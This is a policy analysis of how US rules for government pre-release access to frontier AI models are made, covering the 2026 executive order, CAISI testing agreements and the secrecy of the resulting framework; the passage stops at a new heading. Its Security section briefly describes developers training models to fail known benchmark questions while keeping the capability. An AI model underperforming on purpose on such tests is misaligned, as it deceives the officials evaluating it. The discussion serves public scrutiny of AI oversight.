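# How rules for government access to frontier AI systems are adopted, and whether secrecy weakens accountability

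## What government access to AI models is, and the ways a rule on it can be made

Government access to AI models means a state examining, testing or using an AI system that a private company has built. Governments often get this access before the developer releases the model to others, which is called pre-release access. Officials are most interested in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies have the computing power to build.

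A rule on access sets what the company hands over, to which officials, for how long, and what they may do with what they learn. Legislatures and agencies write some of these rules in public. But in the United States, the current terms for pre-release access are in a document that officials finished by August 1, 2026 and never published. How far anyone can hold officials to account under such a rule depends partly on how they made it.

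### What governments ask for, and why

The simplest request a government can make is for time with a model. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other outside organisations got them (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Officials would also help developers choose which organisations, called "trusted partners", got the models next. Early use may give a hospital or a power company a head start on repairing its own software.

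Testers often want a model in a different state from the one customers will meet. A commercial model comes with safeguards, which make it refuse, for instance, to help break into a computer network. A test of that version measures the refusals as much as the underlying ability, and a thief who copies the model may be able to strip the refusals out. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

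Governments also ask for documents. The fullest American list is in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. It called for companies to report their current and planned training runs, who held a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would have to copy), and how they protected those weights. Companies were also to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The relevant tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of models to influence events, and whether a model could copy itself.

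Officials have given more than one reason for seeking access to AI models. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), its main argument was about defence. Military suppliers would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliably they worked and how well they resisted attack. The department also wanted warning of what hostile states or groups might do with them. The June 2026 order is narrower and focuses on cyber security. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, suggested in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a review window might catch vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model earlier. It also warned that a government that gathers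 sensitive details of many models in its own systems gives spies and criminals a new target, a risk that advocates of access seldom dwell on.

### Six routes to a rule

A US official who wants any of these things has six main ways to turn the wish into a rule.

| Route | Who drafts it | Who sees the draft | Can the public comment? | Who can challenge it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
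| Statute | Legislators and their staff | Everyone, once a member introduces the bill | Informally, through hearings and representatives | Anyone it injures, on constitutional grounds | Everyone within its terms |
| Agency rule with notice and comment | Agency staff, using power from Congress | Everyone | Yes, as of right | Anyone it injures | Everyone within its terms |
| Executive order | White House staff, with agencies | Officials, and any outsiders they choose to brief | No | Anyone it injures, usually after an agency acts on it | Agencies; companies only where a statute supports it |
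| Agreement with a company | The agency and the company | The two parties | No | The parties, if anyone | The parties, if its terms are binding |
| Procurement contract | The buying agency, often with the company | The parties, and bidders where there is a competition | No | The contractor and losing bidders | The parties |
| Order under existing powers | The agency that holds the power | Officials | No | The recipient, on limited grounds | The recipient |

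A statute reaches furthest and lasts longest, since only a later Congress can repeal it. The public can usually read its text well before any vote. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal law on frontier AI. It would require transparency reports and independent verification for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and would block state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). But citizens have no legal right to comment on a bill, and legislators can attach a measure to a bill they feel bound to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

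When an agency makes a binding rule, the public has a right to comment on it first. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the law that gives it the power to act. Anyone may send in data or arguments. The agency must consider them, publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. If the agency skips a step without a good excuse, a court may strike the rule down.

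An executive order needs none of this. The White House drafts it, other agencies review it, and the public normally reads it after the president has signed, though some outsiders may learn of it earlier. Before the June 2026 order came out, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly briefed leading AI developers, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The companies that would give access therefore had some warning of the terms, but other people affected by them had no comparable right to be warned. An executive order is essentially a president's instruction to subordinates, and it can impose duties on a company only through a power that Congress has already granted.

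When a rule is made by agreement, the company helps write it. In August 2024 the body that is now CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. It has also renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

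A procurement contract can carry the same terms with more force, because the government is paying. An agency may make early access, or freedom from certain restrictions, a condition of the purchase. This leverage can fail when a company would rather lose the business. In February 2026, during a dispute over the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Hegseth threatened otherwise to invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct private industry for the national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged the statute ambiguous enough to help either side, depending on what exactly the government demanded. The dispute also shows how one route can lead to another, since the Pentagon began by negotiating and threatened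 compulsion when the talks stalled.

Compulsion under an existing power is the fastest of the six ways, and the most closed. On June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a binding order that tells a single company it needs a licence for a particular export, which can include giving technology to foreign persons. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, applied to the company's Mythos and Fable models and to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched off access to both models. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter or needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Nobody outside the government had any right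 to see the letter before it was issued.

Lawyers disagree about how far such existing powers extend. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identified several promising statutes, including the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, however, rejects the emergency powers act as a basis for compulsory vetting of models and calls the Defense Production Act an unlikely one. The two differ partly because they address different questions. It is easier to find power in these laws to collect information about models than to delay a release until officials have examined the model.

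### How US agencies can skip public comment

Notice and comment is the default for binding rules, but the exceptions are wide, and several of them fit AI and national security well.

The first exemption covers any rule that involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States" (5 U.S.C. § 553(a)(1)). An agency that relies on it does not have to give the public notice or a chance to comment. Its scope is unsettled. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control international trade were a foreign affairs function, which would exempt a large part of economic regulation from the procedure. In *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), trade lawyers said the courts would make the final decision on that. Section 553(a)(2) exempts rules on public contracts, loans and grants, so an agency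 can also set procurement terms without public comment unless another law requires comment.

Good cause is the exception that agencies use most. Under § 553(b)(B), an agency may go straight to a final rule if it finds, and briefly explains in the rule, that the usual steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Judges read this exception narrowly. A threat to public safety can justify using it, but the agency has to document the threat. Agencies can also issue interim final rules, which are binding immediately, and invite comments afterwards. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 116 interim final rules with large economic effects that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them, or 71%.

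They also asked for comments after the fact on 99% of them. But according to an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, agencies never issued a revised final version for 69% of their interim rules under President Obama, and for 82% in the first Trump administration. A comment on a rule already in force seems to carry less weight than a comment on a draft.

Export controls have their own exemption, which goes further than the others. Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most functions under the 2018 export control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment provisions and its chapter on judicial review. A company that receives an "is informed" letter therefore cannot bring the ordinary claim that the agency acted arbitrarily. It would have to make a harder argument, such as that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute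 altogether.

A voluntary scheme may not need an exception. Section 553(b)(A) of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts general statements of policy and rules on agency procedure from notice and comment because they do not bind the public. An agency that only requests access can probably write its terms in private without violating the Act, but companies are then formally free to refuse.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 reporting rule

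The Biden administration sought some of the same information in a different way. Its executive order of October 30, 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building, or planning to build, "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

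Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and "or otherwise" meant that Commerce did not have to write a rule before requesting information. On January 26, 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. The bureau proposed a standing rule on September 11 and accepted public comments until October 11.

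Anyone could read in the Federal Register how the scheme would work. A company planning a training run above the threshold within six months would notify the bureau each quarter. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the thresholds. It asked outsiders whether the thresholds were right, whether quarterly reporting was too frequent and how it should store such sensitive data. The companies' answers would stay confidential under the Defense Production Act. Some of the questions could also stay out of public view, because the bureau listed topics but reserved the right to go beyond them in instructions that only the companies would receive.

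Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, describes the comments in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). The developers objected to details. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year and more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted standardised questions limited to national security. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, challenged the rule's basis, arguing that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law and that no emergency existed. Bullock thought this a reasonable policy complaint but a weak legal one, since Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence many times. He also thought that any lawsuit would probably have to come from a company with a duty to report, and none seemed inclined to sue. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have themselves suffered an injury, so a legally doubtful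 rule may never come before a judge if the regulated companies accept it.

Unlike the voluntary agreements of the same year, the proposal would have been binding. A company that ignored it would have faced civil and possibly criminal penalties, and the bureau rather than the company would have chosen what to ask. Bullock expected some version of it to survive unless the next administration changed course.

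On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order. Commerce never issued the reporting rule in final form, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as a proposal under *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Timing probably had more to do with the rule's failure than law did. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, but repealing a final rule requires rulemaking. The new administration would have had to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons, or persuade a court that it had good cause to skip those steps. That protection might not have held for long, because in April 2025 Trump told agencies to claim good cause when they repealed rules they considered unlawful. The slow, public process would still have produced a sturdier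 rule, but the Biden administration took more than ten months to get from its order to a proposal and then ran out of time.

### Accountability, and two kinds of secrecy

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and must explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. People who defend or attack a closed rule often use the word more loosely, to mean little more than openness.

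The forum can be the public, but it can also be a court, an auditor or a congressional committee that meets in private. Officials could therefore, in principle, keep a rule secret and still be accountable for it, provided that some body with the power to act reads the rule and questions them about it. Publishing a rule online is not enough to make an agency accountable, because the agency must also answer to someone.

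Notice and comment only partly fits Bovens's idea of accountability, which comes after a decision, because the public comments before the agency decides. But the procedure makes the agency put its reasons on the record, and a court can later test the rule against those reasons and strike it down. An agreement between an agency and a developer doesn't automatically create such a record, so someone has to find out about the agreement and demand one.

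Whether anyone can do that depends on the kind of secrecy. David Pozen, an American legal scholar, distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). A secret is shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what it is. It is deep when a small group of officials conceals the secret's existence, so that nobody else knows there is anything to ask for. Most secrets fall somewhere between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they learn it.

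The export control order of June 2026 shows that whether the public learns of an order can depend on the company that receives it. Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) that the government had not disclosed the letter. Anthropic announced on the day the letter arrived that it had received an order and was disabling two models because of it. That made the secret a shallow one, since the public knew the order existed, and within five weeks members of Congress were questioning Kessler about it in an open hearing. If the order had concerned a model that no customer had yet used, and the company had kept quiet, the public would have had no reason to ask about it.

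Secrecy can also be deeper for some parts of a document than for others. Outsiders who know that a set of rules exists can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, sue for it or ask a legislator to demand it. But they can do little about a clause in it if they have no reason to suspect the clause exists.

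## How the United States framework of 2026 was written

### From Mythos to the first draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. The company withheld the model from general release and first gave it to a limited group of companies and organisations to look for weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

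Until then the Trump administration had opposed most oversight of AI. Tech Brew judged that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had probably forced it to change course. The people in charge had also changed. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a champion of deregulation, left that post in late March. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took over much of the work. Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Frazier (2026) recounts in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that Bessent also reportedly thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly. Congress created Cairncross's office in 2021 to coordinate this kind of response.

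Fortune (2026) reported that by the first week of May officials were discussing an executive order to set up a working group of government and industry on how to evaluate models before release. On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow for testing in classified settings. NIST said that evaluators from across the government may take part, and that they send CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. The announcement summarised the agreements in a few sentences but did not reproduce them. Chris Fall had just become CAISI's director, replacing Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

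CAISI took the announcement down that Friday, according to a summary on MEXC of Washington Post reporting, which attributed the removal to sentiment inside the White House. On the following Monday, May 11, a Reuters reporter found an error message at the Commerce Department's link, which later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The removal kept little from the public because NIST had also emailed the announcement as a bulletin. It suggests a disagreement within the government more than an attempt to hide the agreements.

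Officials disagreed about who should test models and whether testing should be voluntary. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. Some intelligence officials wanted testing to be mandatory, according to one of the Washington Post's sources. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had publicly suggested that the government might test models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines.

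### The May draft and the cancelled signing

On Tuesday, May 19, the White House began describing to AI companies a draft order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most capable models. Some of the companies wanted 14 days instead, CNN reported. They had practical reasons, because a developer that takes part releases its models later than a rival that does not, and testers could easily fall behind when developers had recently released six models within three months, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. One industry source asked whether the 90 days would also stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

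Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave input on the draft order from early on, and senior officials had approved it, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of Trump, and more than 60 other conservative figures urged the president to go further and require testing of advanced models.

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Axios reported that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow American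 developers and help China, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Politico also reported another explanation, that the top chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies. Most of this comes from unnamed people, some of whom had an interest in the outcome. But Trump's public explanation closely matches the argument Sacks reportedly made, which makes the lobbying account the more convincing of the two.

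OpenAI supported the draft, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor, so the industry was not united against it. Frazier reports that neither Bessent nor Cairncross, the officials most involved, had any warning that the president would postpone the signing. A few private conversations therefore overturned a draft that several agencies had agreed on.

### Whether the draft was mandatory

Some press reports suggested that the draft would have compelled companies to cooperate. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, which relied on leaked accounts, warned that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models. The Record later described the 90-day period as "previously mandated".

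The leaked text contradicts both descriptions. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. Section 3(b) calls for a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access. The 90 days were a maximum. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The signed order repeats this clause word for word.

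The confusion is understandable, because officials were debating compulsion in early May and revised the order several times before the leak. An earlier version may well have been stricter. The version that Trump declined to sign on May 21 was voluntary. When Sacks warned of a compulsory system, he was predicting how officials might later use the order.

### Section 3 of the signed order

Trump signed the order on June 2, this time in private. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared it with the May draft and found two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that the order Trump signed was practically the same as the one Sacks had delayed.

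Section 3 sets out how the government gets access to models before their release. (Under section 2, officials must separately help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.) Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to do the work: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the White House and, through NIST's director, the Commerce Department. CAISI, which had been testing unreleased models since the previous administration, does not appear in the order. CISA was poorly prepared for a leading role.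 The administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure what AI models can do in cyber security, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

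The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with the national cyber director and others. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold. BGR and other commentators take it to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model crosses it, which seems more practical because someone has to make that decision. On either reading, an intelligence official decides, and the order provides no appeal.

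Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not specify who decides what is appropriate, although Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the NSA director does. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet issued with the order, describes the benchmark as one against which "industry may assess their models". Some companies may therefore see more of the test than the word "classified" suggests.

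Section 3(b) requires the officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and gives it three functions. One lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. A company could check this itself if the threshold were public, but the test is classified, so a company that has not been shown it has to ask, and in doing so has to tell officials about an unfinished product.

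Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can also let officials use a covered frontier model early, for a maximum of 30 days before the date on which it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but if those partners use the model for a month before the general launch, officials could have it two months before the public does. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the framework to set them. The requirements on "use" would presumably determine whether the NSA may use a company's unreleased model in its own operations or only test it.

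Finally, the framework lets developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The order states that this early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing the partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft overall, warned that the same provision in it would let officials pick winners and losers, because organisations left out could be less prepared for new kinds of attack. The White House denied in its fact sheet that it picks winners and losers. Without the selection rules, an organisation that was passed over can't tell why.

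Section 3(c), the clause against licensing, bars anyone from reading *this section* as authority for a mandatory system. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, read the clause more broadly, as forbidding the drug-style approval that some officials had suggested. But it does not take away any power an agency holds under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves such powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them to impose its export control order on Anthropic. Section 5 also rules out any right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

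The order uses the word "classified" only once, before "benchmarking process". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* treats the threshold as classified too, a reasonable inference because it comes from the same process. But the order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. The nondisclosure requirements in section 3(b) concern the government's access to a company's models, not the rules for that access. Trump left the officials free to publish the framework or keep it private, and policymakers and other observers expected to see at least some details.

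### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9, a week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings with other agencies. The order does not require CAISI to stop publishing.

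The Journal's unnamed sources linked the halt to growing fear that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's capabilities could conceivably help someone misuse it. There was also a rivalry, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the reply Gizmodo quotes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

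In September 2025 CAISI reported shortcomings and security risks in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and on May 1, 2026 it published an evaluation of the company's newer V4 Pro. Senator Budd argued in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that such findings helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's role in testing, and asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible".

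The halt made the framework's secrecy worse for outsiders. They had never been able to read the full terms on which companies gave CAISI their models, but they could read reports of some of CAISI's findings and at least judge whether the testers were asking sensible questions.

### Finishing the framework

The officials responsible for writing the framework were having trouble working together. Axios reported in mid-June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped AI policy alongside Sacks, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were both about to leave. The White House said Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together.

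Companies meanwhile kept giving the government early access without published rules. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was expected to resemble these reviews.

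On Monday, August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Reports differ on how much the companies knew by then. According to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported on August 4 that these three companies and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. Both reports could be true if the companies had commented on an outline or an early draft and had not seen the finished text. The difference matters because commenting on detailed terms would have given three companies a chance to shape rules that would apply to their competitors. Section 3(b) required officials to design the framework with developers but did not require them to consult anyone else.

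White House staff went over the framework with companies on August 4. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended, according to Forlini. Her sources described the text as a "current draft", although the official had said the work was finished. Perhaps officials had met the deadline with a version they still expected to change. The participants discussed open-source models, which anyone can download and run, but Axios' sources gave no details. Such models could pose a problem for a scheme of this kind, because a developer cannot take them back after release.

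Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Only companies that were part of the process would get the details. The White House declined to comment on that report, but the official who had confirmed the framework's completion had already told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

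That remark is the closest the White House has come to a public explanation. It implies that at least part of the framework is unclassified and that officials chose to keep it private. The official did not identify any harm that publication would do. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the meeting would have to decide whether to join the scheme without reading its terms. Foreign governments were in a similar position, because nobody had said whether any of them could be trusted partners.

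In Pozen's terms this is a shallow secret, because the public can learn from the published order that the framework exists and what subjects it should cover. Anything that officials and companies added beyond the order's three functions may be a deeper secret.

### Public agreements in the autumn

The administration handled its next agreement with the industry very differently. On September 29, after a White House meeting, Trump posted the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on Truth Social. (That day, he also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

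The accord commits the companies to four measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any risk that they break into computer systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor is to check it again. A committee of independent board members is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

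Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Because the text is public, critics could point to these gaps within days. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of the four measures gives officials access to a model, which may have made the accord easier to publish than the framework.

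On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which reports to Trump and Wiles. Trump made its purpose and leading members public, but much of the rest came from press reports of its charter. Hindustan Times noted in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* that the White House had not released detailed information. Under the reported charter, the task force has 120 days to send Trump a report on subjects including standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government.

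On December 3, members of the task force met the companies that signed the accord, and the White House published the resulting deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). These promises are modest, but anyone can check in January whether the companies announced their plans on time.

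The accord and its deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves. The voluntary framework, which the White House had still not published by early December 2026, sets the terms on which officials examine a covered frontier model before its release.

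## The case for keeping the framework closed

No senior official has explained at length why the framework should stay private. The White House did not reply in August when a reporter asked for its reasons, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported two defences circulating at the time: national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The rest of the case has to come from scattered remarks, a letter officials sent in a lawsuit, and scholarship that is mostly about other subjects.

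That letter, dated October 30, is the fullest official account. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it found, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the letter, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the seven-page framework itself. Officials claimed three exemptions for it, covering national security, information that another statute protects, and internal advice.

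The national security exemption applies only to material that officials have properly classified. But in August a White House official implied that at least part of the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or they may have classified only some passages.

Officials could be keeping four things secret: the test questions, the threshold at which a frontier model is covered, the findings on a particular model, and the procedure (who examines a model, for how long and on what terms). An argument for hiding one may do little to justify hiding another.

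### Security

A test of hacking skill partly reveals which attacks its designers know about. Hickok (2026) criticised the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepted that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. If the tasks use unpatched flaws, publishing the tasks would also reveal those flaws to attackers. Publishing the threshold would reveal less, but it would still show foreign governments how much hacking skill the NSA considers dangerous.

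Developers could misuse the questions too. Designation as a covered frontier model can mean a month's delay, so a company might train its model to fail the known questions while keeping the skill they are supposed to measure. Publishing the questions can also inflate scores by accident, because questions posted online tend to end up in training data, where a model can learn the answers.

This is a good reason to keep the test questions from developers. But if officials show companies the test, as the White House fact sheet implied they might, hiding it from everyone else does little to stop those companies from tuning their models to it. Secrecy does still keep the test from foreign attackers.

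Findings on a particular model are also sensitive because they could be useful in cyber operations. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argued that the scheme is really about giving the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both offensive and defensive operations and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and advance knowledge of what a model can break is most useful while few others have it. This defence of secrecy is franker than any the White House has given. It would justify withholding the findings, and probably also some of what officials do with a model during their 30 days.

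Hiding the procedure is harder to justify on these grounds. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Theresa Payton, chief information officer under President George W. Bush, called national security a primary concern but thought the government could also be transparent.

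The best argument for keeping the framework closed is that a procedure can reveal priorities and gaps. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers only closed models, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. An attacker could infer that open models escape this review, and a spy could infer that earlier versions of a closed model usually stay with the company. Government lawyers often make a general form of this argument in secrecy cases, known as the mosaic theory, which holds that details that are harmless alone may reveal something important when an adversary combines them.

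That is a reason to black out some passages, such as any that describe where officials store the models, but a less convincing reason to withhold all seven pages. One gap, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, is that the framework sets no public standard for reporting incidents. An attacker gains little from knowing that, but legislators and companies could press officials to fix it. The published order already reveals a larger gap, which is that the benchmark tests only cyber capabilities.

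### Confidentiality

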